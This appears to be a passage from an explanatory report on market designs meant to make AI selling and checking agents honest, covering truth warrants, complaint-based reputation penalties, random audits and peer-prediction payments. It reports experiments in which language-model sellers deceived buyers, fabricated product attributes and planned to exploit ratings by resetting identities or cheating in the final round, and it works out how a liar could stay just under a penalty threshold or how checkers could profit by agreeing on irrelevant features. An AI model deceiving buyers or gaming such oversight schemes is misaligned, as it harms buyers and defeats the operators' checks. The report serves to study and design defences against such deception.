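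Warranted products also made their first sale about three rounds sooner than unwarranted ones. This suggests that warrants can help a seller that has no ratings yet.

But buyers as a group did worse with warrants. Warranted products cost 20% more, buyers had no extra money to spend, and total sales were 11.4% lower. Some buyers also challenged true claims in the hope of winning the bond, and lost their fees.

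The experiment provides better evidence about buyers than about sellers, because the sellers were simple programs with set strategies. One was always honest and always offered a warrant, one always cheated, and another stayed honest until the last round. The draft reports fewer false claims in the market with warrants, but notes that this result still needs statistical testing. The adjudicator was a program that had access to every product's true quality and never made a mistake.

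Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, let language models choose their own strategies for selling to human buyers. The models deceived buyers without being told to, and warrants reduced the deception. This experiment also involved 250 people, about 5,000 rounds of sales and much the same research team, so it may not be fully independent of the other one.

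### A market of AI agents

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human buyers with agents as well. Its simulation, TruthMarketTwin, has ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and lasts ten rounds. In each round, a seller decides what to make, how to advertise it and whether to offer a warrant. Buyers learn the true quality after paying, and can then rate the seller and challenge a warranted claim.

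A high-quality product costs 4 to make and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs 2 and is worth 4. The platform sets the price at 8 for products advertised as high quality and 3 for those advertised as low quality. The bond on a claim of high quality is 8, and a challenge costs 1.

| Product | Advertised as | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | 4 | 4 |
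| Low quality | Low quality | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality | High quality | 6 | −4 |
| Low quality | High quality, with a warrant that a buyer successfully challenges | −2 | 3 |

If buyers successfully challenge a share p of warranted lies, such a lie earns 6 − 8p on average. An honest high-quality sale earns 4, so lying is the worse choice when

6 − 8p < 4, which means p > 1/4

The paper's appendix derives the same threshold as the break-even condition with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 8. Buyers also have a good reason to challenge, because a cheated buyer pays 1 and receives 8.

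The threshold applies to a single sale, but a liar can make more products on the same budget. A seller may spend 18 on production in each round, enough for four high-quality products or nine low-quality ones. If bonds don't count towards that budget, nine warranted lies earn 54 − 72p, while four honest sales earn 16. Honest selling then earns more only if buyers successfully challenge more than 53% of the lies.

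A liar can also leave off the warrant and keep the full 6. The threshold in the appendix therefore applies only to warranted products, and warrants deter lying only if buyers refuse to pay for high quality without a warrant. If buyers refuse, honest sellers offer a warrant on every high-quality product and liars can't find buyers. Without warrants, careful buyers would have to assume that every claim of high quality was a lie and buy only products advertised as low quality.

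The buyers in the simulation had much more money than they needed and bought everything on offer, so a seller that cared only about profit should have lied on every sale and never offered a warrant. The GPT-4o sellers behaved differently, as these averages per run show.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality products sold as low quality | 95.2 | 83.0 |
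| Low-quality products sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234.0 | 1,625.4 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776.0 | 1,485.4 |

Counterfeits, meaning low-quality products sold as high quality, fell from 13% of sales to 3%. The drop is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, although each market had only five runs.

The money at stake may not have caused this. Even without warrants, sellers clearly weren't just following the payoffs, because they passed up most of the 5,400 in total profit they could have made by lying on every sale. In the market with warrants, their instructions also described the penalty for a misleading claim in detail, and reading about it may have been enough to change their behavior. The experiment on market-dividing firms left the same question open.

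The totals also suggest that sellers rarely or never paid the penalty. In the market with warrants, 364.6 sales at a profit of 4, 83.0 at a profit of 1 and 14.0 counterfeits at a profit of 6 add up to exactly the reported profit of 1,625.4. Either no seller lost a bond, or the reported profits leave out lost bonds. If no seller lost one, the sellers who still lied either sold without a warrant or had buyers who didn't challenge them.

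Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers in the ratings-only market what they would do if given five opportunities to abuse the rating system. Every seller said it would switch to low quality in the final round, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. In 63% of answers, sellers chose to escape bad reviews by taking a new identity, and in 43% they chose to cheat at the start, before buyers had any ratings. Fewer chose to gain a good reputation with low prices (23%) or to cheat while ratings were delayed (16%). Sellers chose between two suggested answers, and in the question about identity, they were told that they had already committed fraud. But they did reset their identities about 11 times per run. A bond is harder to escape in these ways, because the seller can still lose it in the last round and doesn't get it back by changing its name.

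In another test, the researchers began each run with a message meant to put sellers under financial pressure. The table shows the average number of counterfeits sold.

| Message to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants work less well in a price war because competition reduces honest sellers' profits. But the price-war message didn't change any prices or costs in the simulation, so a warranted lie was as unprofitable as before. Results also varied so much between runs that the weak effect could be due to chance.

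More oddly, sellers with ratings alone sold fewer than 10 counterfeits under pressure, compared with 45.8 in the main experiment. This may be because sellers could message one another in the pressure tests, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they could in the main experiment. Whatever the cause, it reduced lying at least as much as the warrants did. The paper also gives a much higher figure for a ratings-only market, 131.6 counterfeits listed per run. The direction of the main result is therefore more believable than its size. Newer models might also respond to the payoffs quite differently from GPT-4o.

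### Claims that nobody can settle

In *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (2026), Jim Harper and Jane Bambauer call the results on warrants promising. They are more sceptical in a companion piece, *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* (2026). One of their objections is that many misleading statements are neither true nor false. For example, the claim that cancer deaths continue to rise is true of the raw figures but false once they are adjusted for age, and "Democracy is doomed" is too vague to test.

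Van Alstyne's partial refunds deal with some half-truths. He also replies that every useful rule has borderline cases, so warrants should be judged by whether they handle those cases better than platforms do now. Product claims are often easier to settle than political ones. A seller's agent could warrant that a battery lasts ten hours in a named test, which leaves little to argue about. But it could instead call the battery "exceptional", which would leave nothing to challenge.

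Claims can also change. Harper and Bambauer point out that journalists keep updating news stories, so it is unclear which version a bond should cover. A warrant could cover one exact wording at one time, but even a fixed wording can become false. Textbooks that counted nine planets were right until astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006. A time limit on challenges protects speakers from such revisions, but it also protects liars whose lies take longer to expose.

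### Who judges

Harper and Bambauer write that retired judges would be credible but expensive, and that many people distrust experts. The parties will also put pressure on whoever decides, apart from any bribes.

Under Van Alstyne's proposal, one body would define what counts as false, a fact-checker or random jury would apply the definition to each case, and the platform would only move the money. He considers it enough for both sides to accept the procedure beforehand, even if the losing side disagrees with the verdict. A new jury for each case should also be harder to discredit than a permanent body with a record of unpopular rulings.

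Harper and Bambauer doubt that ordinary people can apply a legal standard such as "materially misleading" during a political fight. An AI jury would be cheaper and faster, but its members may all make the same mistake if they run on similar models. For some product claims, checking the manufacturer's catalogue would settle the matter without a jury.

### Who takes part

Warrants rely on people to challenge false claims, and Harper and Bambauer doubt that the rewards would attract those who know the most. They give the example of a congressional staffer who can prove that the boss takes bribes but won't give up a job for $10,000. News organizations with little money may also not want to risk it on bonds.

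The staffer's problem is serious for secrets but less so for claims that outsiders can check. An agent could search thousands of warranted claims and challenge those that conflict with a public record, and the bonds might pay for the search. If there are few challengers, each bond has to be larger to deter the same lie.

A liar can also decline to offer a warrant, which leaves challengers nothing to win. Harper and Bambauer describe markets that get around this by letting people bet on whether a claim is true without the speaker's involvement. Enrique Guerra-Pujol has proposed such markets for conspiracy theories. But these markets still need someone to settle the bets, and when few people trade, one rich participant can move the price.

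### Liars who can afford the bond

A bond large enough to keep an ordinary seller from lying may not deter a large company. Van Alstyne proposes raising the bond for each speaker that keeps losing bonds, until it stops lying. Speakers without much money could have a fact-checker approve a claim in advance, and an investor could then put up the bond at little risk.

Raising the bond after each lie takes time to deter a liar. Suppose a company gains 5,000 from each lie, loses its bond every time, and faces a bond that starts at 100 and doubles after each loss. It will tell six lies before the bond exceeds the gain, earning 30,000 and losing 6,300 in bonds. Starting with a bond closer to the harm a lie would do avoids most of this, and Van Alstyne recommends setting it at the expected harm. Raising the bond also requires the platform to recognize the same liar each time, so a company that can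 open new accounts could keep posting the starting bond.

### Whether anyone wants the truth

Harper and Bambauer think the biggest obstacle may be the audience. Many people choose news that flatters their own side. A warrant adds little to a story they already want to believe, so a speaker with such an audience has no reason to risk a bond.

An agent that shops for someone is in a different position, because its user pays for a bad purchase. If the assistants that recommended the invented wristband had preferred claims backed by a bond, the promoter would have had to risk money on a product that anyone could show didn't exist. But makers of real wristbands would also have had to post bonds, and they have little reason to do so until assistants start to prefer claims backed by one.

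## Can reputation deter lies that nobody can check?

A bond deters a lie only when someone can prove the claim false. A reputation score needs less proof because it adds up many small signs of past conduct, such as ratings and complaints. An operator can also compute a score for every seller, including those that would never post a bond.

### What a good score is worth

When customers use reputation scores to decide whom to deal with, an agent's past conduct affects its future income. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes reputation as capital with two parts, the quality of an agent's ratings and the length of the record behind them. A five-star average from three customers brings in less business than the same average from three thousand.

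A good score also brings an agent more business, and so more money it could steal. Suppose an agent handles payments of 1,000 a month for its customers, keeps 10% as a fee, and could instead steal 50%. It can earn 100 a month honestly or take 500 once, so it earns more by staying honest only if it expects more than five months of business. An agent with ten times the business needs the same five months, because the fee and the possible theft both grow tenfold, so a better score doesn't by itself make an agent safer to deal with.

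Growth can even make the agent less safe if the cost of starting again is fixed. Suppose a cheater can rebuild its business for 200. If we count only the current month, as Gatta and colleagues do in their first comparison, cheating earns more than honesty once the agent handles over 500 in payments. A bond that grows with the business avoids this problem. If the agent stakes 40% of the payments it handles and loses the stake when it cheats, cheating earns it only 10% of those payments, the same as its fee.

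A reputation score deters lying less when a seller is about to leave or can take a new identity, as the GPT-4o sellers' plans showed. Human sellers seem to behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left. Honest new sellers have no record to show, and *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) warns that reputation can entrench incumbents.

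Customers also have to act on the scores. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while deceptive ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The buyers, which ran on leading language models, did not use this gap systematically, but they still avoided most of the bad cars. When nine of the twelve sellers were deceptive, those nine took only 10 to 17% of the revenue. In a market with six deceptive sellers, instructing buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller score cut the deceptive sellers' share of revenue by about 30%.

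### Merchants that pad their listings

The used-car buyers learned a car's true quality after paying, but many product claims are harder to check. A buyer may never find out whether a tea is organic, and the market's operator usually can't either. The operator sees only complaints, which some misled customers never make and some satisfied customers make by mistake. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a reputation penalty for this situation and tested it on merchants run by four language models.

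The researchers built their markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and part of a product's record, then wrote its own listing. An added attribute counted as a fabrication if the full record didn't support it. Some unsupported additions may have been guesses rather than lies, since the merchants saw only part of the record.

The merchants still fabricated attributes when instructed to list only genuine ones. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were 63 to 80%, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. The researchers then tried six wordings of the instruction, including a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. The most effective was a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty. When the merchants were under pressure to win sales, the warning reduced the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini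 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rate was still 81% for Gemma-3-27B and 72% for Llama-3.3-70B.

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers applied the pressure. In one version, they told merchants that beating competitors was their only objective. In the other, they told merchants to ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could easily take as permission to ignore the honesty instruction. The experiment therefore shows how merchants respond to conflicting orders, not how often they would lie if left alone. Real sellers may well give their agents such orders, though.

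False claims won sales in an experiment where model buyers chose between two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with false features. Llama chose the padded listing almost every time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini did so at least 95% of the time. Gemma chose it 80% of the time when it had one false feature and 90 to 99% of the time when it had several. The buyers' choice was reasonable, because the padded product would have been better if its description were true, and they had no seller ratings to consult and no way to check the claims.

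### A penalty based on complaints

Yang and colleagues call their penalty CARP, short for Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty. It starts from the complaint rate D:

D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H) + noise

The harm done by false claims, H, is the share of the seller's added claims that are false, scaled by how many buyers the seller reaches. A misled buyer complains with probability p_det, and a satisfied buyer complains by mistake with probability p_false. The operator sees D but not H.

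The simplest rule would lower a seller's score in proportion to D. That punishes honest sellers, because they get mistaken complaints too. CARP instead subtracts

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

from the seller's score r, which runs from 0 to 1 and appears to the merchant as zero to five stars. Three choices shape the penalty:

- τ is the complaint rate that CARP forgives. In the experiments, mistaken complaints ran at about 5% and τ was about 7.5%. Only complaints above that level count, and a seller below it loses nothing.
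- λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers. Buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. The researchers used a λ of about 3.6, which assumes that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect score.
- c sets the overall strength.

After each round, the score also recovers a fraction ρ of its distance from 1.

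To see how this works, suppose an honest seller and a lying one both start with a score of 0.8, or four stars. The liar invents 80% of the claims it adds, so H is 0.8 if its listing reaches all the buyers it could. Let 30% of misled buyers complain in both rounds, and take c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1 as illustrative values. The honest seller's complaint rate is 5%. The liar's is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 25%

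In round 1, the liar's penalty is

0.5 × (1 + 3.6 × 0.8) × (0.25 − 0.075) = 0.34

The seller's score recovers by 0.02 and loses 0.34, which leaves 0.48. In round 2 the complaint rate is the same, but the penalty is smaller because the seller is now less trusted.

| | Honest seller | Lying seller |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | 5% | 25% |
| Starting score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Penalty in round 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
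| Score after round 1 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Penalty in round 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Score after round 2 | 0.84 | 0.29 |

A penalty on all complaints would have to be 1.36 times the complaint rate to lower the liar's score by the same 0.34 in round 1. At that strength, the honest seller's mistaken complaints would gradually lower its score to 0.32, or 1.6 stars.

### Who the penalty spares

The researchers compared CARP with five other penalties in simulated markets of 30 merchants. Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under CARP, 96% under each of three established methods for scoring sellers or detecting a change in their conduct, 91% under a strong flat penalty, and 89% under a version of CARP that forgave no complaints. The share of buyers misled plus the share of sales that honest sellers lost was also lowest under CARP on all four models. The penalty helps buyers even when a liar never reforms,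 because a merchant with a low score sells less.

The 100% may not hold for small sellers, whose complaint rates vary more by chance. Two complaints would put an honest seller with 20 buyers in a round over the 7.5% limit. If 5% of buyers complain by mistake, that seller would exceed the limit in about one round in four, while a seller with 1,000 buyers would almost never exceed it.

The operator also has to estimate how common mistaken complaints are. Yang and colleagues suggest looking at the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming they are nearly honest. But if most sellers fabricate, as they did in the first test, even those with fewer complaints may be lying, and CARP would then treat too many complaints as mistaken. The researchers suggest looking further down the range in such markets. The operator can't estimate λ from complaints alone, because they don't show how much less often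 people complain about trusted sellers. It has to assume a figure or audit some claims.

### Making merchants notice the cost

The penalty alone hardly changed how much the merchants lied. Their instructions stated that sales depended on reputation and included their own star rating. But the merchants had to work out for themselves that false claims were lowering that rating, and most evidently didn't.

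The researchers therefore added a reflection step called SPARC. After a round in which a merchant's score fell, a program inserted a short note stating that whatever the merchant had changed in its last listing was hurting it and should be reversed. The note didn't mention honesty or false claims. A second version kept a reminder in place for the rest of the run.

To separate the effect of the note from that of the penalty, the researchers gave two other groups a note of similar length at the same moments, asking them only to review how they organized and worded their listings. One of these groups faced the penalty and the other didn't, and they fabricated about equally often. Merchants with both the penalty and the lasting SPARC reminder fabricated less often than the group with the neutral note and no penalty, by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most and by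 17 and 34 points in the other two. Gemma's fabrication rate ended at 16% and Llama's at 20%. Without the lasting reminder, merchants went back to fabricating once their scores recovered.

Yang and colleagues think the merchants stopped lying out of self-interest, because they saw that it was losing them sales. The merchants' written explanations offer some support, since 62 to 80% of them linked a fall in score or sales to a claim the merchant had added. But the note also told the merchants what to do, so some may simply have obeyed it. No merchant received the note without a penalty, so the experiment didn't test the two explanations separately. When the instructions instead warned merchants in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6 to 31% under SPARC.

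For an operator, the explanation may matter less than who sends the note. A market could send it to every merchant whose score falls, because it already has the score. A merchant's owner could filter the note out, but would then keep losing sales.

### How much lying can stay hidden

A forgiven complaint rate gives liars some room. A merchant that knows the rates can lie just enough to keep its complaints at τ and never lose any reputation. If τ is set a fraction m above the rate of mistaken complaints, and the merchant reaches all its possible buyers, the share of its added claims that it can invent is

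f* = m × p_false / (p_det − p_false)

If m = 0.5, the rate of mistaken complaints is 5%, and 30% of misled buyers complain, then f* is 0.025/0.25, or 10%. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a liar would mislead 2.3% of buyers under their standard settings. The figure rises to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common.

The 2.3% figure looks too low for a trusted seller. A seller that never exceeds the limit keeps gaining reputation, and buyers complain least about sellers with high scores. With the researchers' λ, even if every misled buyer complained about a seller with no reputation, only about 22% would complain about a seller with a perfect one. By the same formula, that seller could invent 15% of its added claims without exceeding the limit. The harsher penalty for trusted sellers doesn't help, because it multiplies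 the amount over the limit, which is zero here. The operator could give sellers with many buyers a narrower margin, since their complaint rates vary less by chance.

The four language models tested were bad at this calculation. When the researchers told merchants to stay just below the limit without telling them where it was, the merchants fabricated 47 to 77% of their added claims and their scores collapsed, though they still misled 24 to 35% of buyers. But all four models are older, and a seller could use an ordinary program to do the arithmetic.

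The formula also shows when complaints stop deterring lies. If only 7.5% of misled buyers complain, f* reaches 100%, and the merchant can invent everything it adds without a penalty. That could easily happen with a claim such as "organic", because a buyer who can't taste the difference has no reason to complain.

### Adding random audits

An operator depends less on complaints if it can check a sample of the work. *AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) combines random audits with stakes and reputation in a system for sharing the revenue from AI-generated images. Computing providers in that system could cheat by skimping on the work they are paid for. They don't make claims about products, but they face much the same choice as a merchant who could lie.

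Suppose a job pays 100, doing it properly costs 60, and skimping saves 48. A provider caught skimping loses its pay, its stake and some future business. If 10% of jobs are audited, these losses must total more than 480 to make skimping unprofitable. The lost pay is 100, so the stake and lost future income must together exceed 380. If a damaged reputation costs 200 in future income, a stake of just over 180 is enough. Without reputation, the stake must exceed 380.

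The researchers then let 100 simulated agents learn from experience for 500 rounds. The table shows how often the agents chose honesty at the end.

| Rules | Honest choices |
|---|---|
| No audits, stakes or reputation | 1.2% |
| 10% of jobs audited, with stakes | 89.1% |
| 10% of jobs audited, with stakes and reputation | 95.7% |
| Every job audited, with stakes | 98.8% |

Reputation closed about two thirds of the gap in results between auditing 10% of jobs and auditing all of them. Shi and colleagues estimate that it did as much good as raising the audit rate from 10% to about 14%.

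These agents were simple learning programs, not language models. Each kept one running estimate of what honesty earned and another of what cheating earned, and usually chose the higher. At the end they still chose at random about 2.4% of the time. If half of those random choices were cheats, they account for all of the 1.2% cheating rate under full audits. With 10% audits and stakes alone, about a tenth of the agents seem to have settled on cheating, presumably because they were caught too rarely. Language models might learn faster or, like the merchants without SPARC, fail to connect a loss with its cause.

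Stakes couldn't make up for very rare audits. The researchers varied the cost of the work and the savings from cheating, and looked for stakes that would make honesty more profitable than cheating in 99% of cases. When fewer than 5% of jobs were audited, even a stake of fifteen times the pay was not enough. This is a problem for markets in claims, where an audit may mean buying a jacket and testing it in the rain. That is usually much harder than repeating a provider's computation to check it.

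### Experts whose work nobody can judge

Economists use the term credence goods for services that customers can't judge even after paying for them, such as many repairs, medical treatments and legal advice. A client whose contract contains a hidden flaw may be satisfied and leave a good rating.

Ratings can still help in such markets when the customers are people. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023) reports a field experiment in which online ratings helped identify sellers who offered appropriate quality at reasonable prices, particularly on sites that filtered out untrustworthy reviews. Presumably some customers had learned of bad work, for instance from a second repairer.

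A provider's promise to pay if its work fails is a signal of quality, but a client can collect only after proving that the work failed. When the provider is an AI system, a second opinion may come from a system with the same blind spots. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) analyses how this affects the promise.

Suppose a failure costs the client 10,000 and the client can prove 85% of failures. The promise must be worth at least 10,000/0.85, or about 11,800, to cover the client's loss on average. If a checker misses 40% of the provable failures because its model makes the same mistakes as the provider's, the client can prove only 51% of failures, and the promise must be worth at least about 19,600.

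The provider may not be able to make such a promise credible. It can't pay more than it owns or has insured, and some courts refuse to enforce payments far above the actual loss. If the lower of these limits is twice the loss (20,000), the promise still works at an overlap of 40% but fails above about 41%. If the limit is 1.2 times the loss, the promise fails at an overlap of just over 2%.

Bauer applies this calculation to six kinds of expert work in four countries. At an overlap of 40%, the promise works in 12 of the 24 combinations if professional insurance covers failures by AI. With the insurance exclusions for generative AI that began in January 2026, it works in four. These counts are rough because Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose plausible values rather than estimating them from a market. The evidence that models make the same mistakes is stronger. Bauer cites a comparison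 of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. In another study, AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

The same overlap would weaken a reputation based on complaints. Suppose 30% of misled clients would normally complain, but their own agents miss three quarters of those failures because they share the expert's blind spots. The complaint rate among misled clients would then fall to 7.5%, the level at which CARP no longer penalizes any amount of lying. Bauer also cites evidence that models from different families share mistakes because their training data is similar, so asking an agent from another company may help less than expected.

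The problem doesn't arise where a program can check the work exactly, as with code that must compile or accounts that must balance. For legal or medical advice, clients need a checker that has information or methods the expert's model lacks.

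## Can honest reports be rewarded when the truth is never revealed?

Bonds and complaints both fail when nobody ever finds out whether a claim was true. An operator can still ask several agents to check the same claim and pay each one according to how its report relates to the others'. This approach, called peer prediction, builds on an older method for paying forecasters once the outcome is known.

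### Paying for honest probabilities

Suppose an agent is 70% confident that a new battery will last ten hours in next month's test, and a buyer wants to know how confident it is. If the agent reports a probability of q, the buyer could pay it q if the battery passes and 1 − q if it fails. An honest report of 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average, but a claim of certainty would earn 0.70, so this rule encourages exaggeration.

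A proper scoring rule is a payment under which the honest probability earns the most on average. One version of the quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the battery passes and 1 − q² if it fails. For an agent whose real belief is p, the average payment works out to

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it lowers the agent's expected score unless q equals p. An agent with a belief of 0.7 expects to score 0.79 if it reports 0.7, 0.75 if it reports 0.5, and 0.70 if it reports 1.

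The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual result. A report of 0.7 earns ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the battery passes and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it fails. These payments are negative, but the buyer can add a constant to them all or multiply them all by a positive number without changing which report earns the most. The rule heavily penalizes overconfidence, because an agent that gives zero probability to something that then happens owes an infinite amount.

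### Another report in place of the truth

If nobody will ever test the battery, paying agents simply for agreeing with each other can reward false reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why with the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones, or 65% overall. A buyer who has a bad experience should suspect that the product is bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the operator pays for matching the next review, the disappointed buyer can expect to earn more by writing a positive review.

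Their solution treats each review as a forecast of another review. A program uses the first buyer's review to estimate how likely a second buyer is to report a good experience, then uses a scoring rule to score that forecast against the second buyer's actual review. A bad review counts as a forecast of 54%, and a good review as a forecast of 71%. The disappointed buyer believes the 54% figure, so it wants the program to use that forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, it earns −0.69 on average for an honest review and −0.75 for a false one. The buyer doesn't have to do the calculation itself, but it must trust the program to do it correctly.

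Honesty is an equilibrium here because it is each buyer's best choice if the others are honest. The operator can also multiply the payments until they cover the effort of writing a careful review or outweigh a conflict of interest, but that can get expensive. In the example, the lie costs the buyer less than 0.07, so the payments would have to be about 15 times as large to outweigh a gain of 1 from the seller.

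The program also needs the probabilities, which Miller and colleagues suggest estimating from past reviews. If a buyer has relevant information that the program lacks, the program's forecast no longer matches the buyer's, and the buyer may slant its review to correct the forecast. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest letting buyers report such information separately.

Honesty also isn't the only equilibrium. If every buyer always writes a good review, each earns ln 0.71 = −0.34, well above the honest average of −0.63, and nobody gains by being the only one to write a bad review. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, describes this as a general weakness of the method, because uninformative equilibria can pay at least as well as honesty. Miller and colleagues propose taking each buyer's payment from another buyer, so that the group as a whole can't profit. But buyers who always write good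 reviews then do no worse than honest ones, and they avoid the effort of forming an opinion.

### Answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the operator to know the probabilities. It asks each participant for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Participants earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. They also receive a separate payment for accurate predictions.

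The method relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others. In the example above, buyers who had a bad experience expect 46% of the others to have had one too, while buyers who had a good experience expect only 29%. The disappointed buyers therefore think the rest underestimate how common bad experiences are.

Suppose a large group of buyers answers honestly. If the product is bad, 55% of them report a bad experience, while the geometric average of their predictions, which the serum uses, is about 37.5%. The answer "bad" then scores ln(0.55/0.375) = 0.38. If the product is good, only 15% report a bad experience, the average prediction is about 31%, and the same answer scores −0.73. A disappointed buyer is 79% sure that the product is bad, so its expected score is 0.15 for answering "bad" and −0.19 for answering "good".

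*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method mainly by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items did not exist. The paper reports that people who claimed to recognize these made-up items scored much lower, and that people became more truthful when their pay depended on their scores. The serum might therefore catch an agent that pretends to know an invented wristband. It would help less if most of the agents had already read the promoter's articles, because they would be honest in saying they recognized the wristband.

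### Paying for agreement above chance

When agents check many similar claims, the operator can measure how often two agents would agree by chance, without using predictions. An agent's payment is the rate at which it agrees with another agent on the same claim, minus the rate at which its answer to one claim matches the other agent's answer to a different claim. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work by Dasgupta and Ghosh in 2013, which covered yes-or-no questions.

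Suppose half of the claims are true, and two checkers are each right 80% of the time, independently. On the same claim, they agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total of 0.68. Their answers on different claims match half the time. Each checker earns the difference, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. The table shows what happens if one or both do something else.

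| What the checkers do | Match on the same claim | Match on different claims | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One always says "true", the other is honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One inverts its answers, the other is honest | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 for the inverter |
| Both invert their answers | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both report an irrelevant feature they can both see | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

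The subtraction matters most when true and false claims are not equally common. If 90% of claims are true, two honest checkers still agree 68% of the time, but a checker that always says "true" agrees with an honest one 74% of the time. Paying for agreement alone would therefore favour the lazy checker. After the subtraction, the lazy checker earns nothing and the honest ones earn about 0.065. Because this reward is smaller, the operator has to scale up payments when false claims are rare, or checking won't be worth the effort.

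The scheme rewards care as well as honesty. If claims are equally likely to be true or false, a checker that raises its accuracy from 80% to 90% earns 0.24 instead of 0.18, even if the other checker stays at 80%.

### Checkers that care about risk

These payments are averages, which may not be what an agent or its owner cares about. Suppose the two checkers have only two claims to compare. An honest checker scores −1, the worst possible result, if it gives different answers to the two claims and the other checker disagrees with it on both. The chance of this is about 5%. A checker that always says "true" is certain to score 0. If the owner shuts down any agent with a very bad score, the agent is safer giving the same answer every time.

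Zhang and colleagues found that no existing scheme rules out this problem without strong assumptions about how the checkers' answers are related. One solution, which Miller and colleagues had already proposed for people who dislike risk, is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In the example with 80% accuracy, an honest checker would win 59% of the time, one that always says "true" 50%, and one that is alone in reversing its answers 41%. Because there are only two outcomes, any checker that prefers winning to losing should be honest, regardless of its attitude to risk.

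But a single lottery makes the payment depend heavily on luck, so Zhang and colleagues divide the claims into groups and hold a lottery for each. They also propose a scheme for yes-or-no questions called enforced agreement, in which the operator decides in advance how many "true" answers each checker should give. If a checker gives too many or too few, a program changes randomly chosen answers to reach that number. The operator then pays checkers simply for agreeing, since they can no longer gain by giving the more common answer too often. In simulations with 50 workers, this scheme needed the lowest payments to get a given amount of effort from them.

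### Agreeing on something other than the truth

Two checkers that both invert their answers earn the same 0.18 as two honest ones, because inverting both answers doesn't change whether they agree. The payment scheme therefore has several equilibria, and the operator can't tell from the payments alone which one the checkers are using. A few claims with known answers would reveal the inversion, since honest checkers would get 80% of them right and inverters only 20%.

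Reporting an irrelevant feature is a more serious problem, because it pays nearly three times as much as honesty and takes almost no effort. For example, if half of all product listings have more than 100 words, two agents could say "true" to the long ones and "false" to the short ones. They wouldn't need to agree on this beforehand, because they might learn the shortcut if an operator trained them both on these payments. Two models trained on similar data might also respond in the same way to a confident tone or a familiar brand, and earn more that way than by checking the listings.

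Claims with known answers would expose these agents too, because an agent can't tell from a listing's length whether its claims are true. But the agents must not be able to tell the test claims from the rest, or they can save their effort for the tests.

### A small model as scorekeeper

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to long written answers. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which the researchers call the expert, estimates how likely it is that one participant would write its answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer served as help earns

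ln P(target's answer, given the helper's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If reading the helper's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the text from 1% to 2%, the helper scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Each participant takes a turn as helper for the others, and its total score is the sum over those turns. The expert only has to predict text, so it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

If all the models share the same expectations about how their answers relate, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays more. The proof leaves out irrelevant features, because a participant in the theory can only report its own answer or alter it. A second theorem allows the models to have different expectations. It guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that no participant can gain more than ε by being the only one to abandon honesty, provided that the participants and the experts each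 number at least

16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + A/δ)

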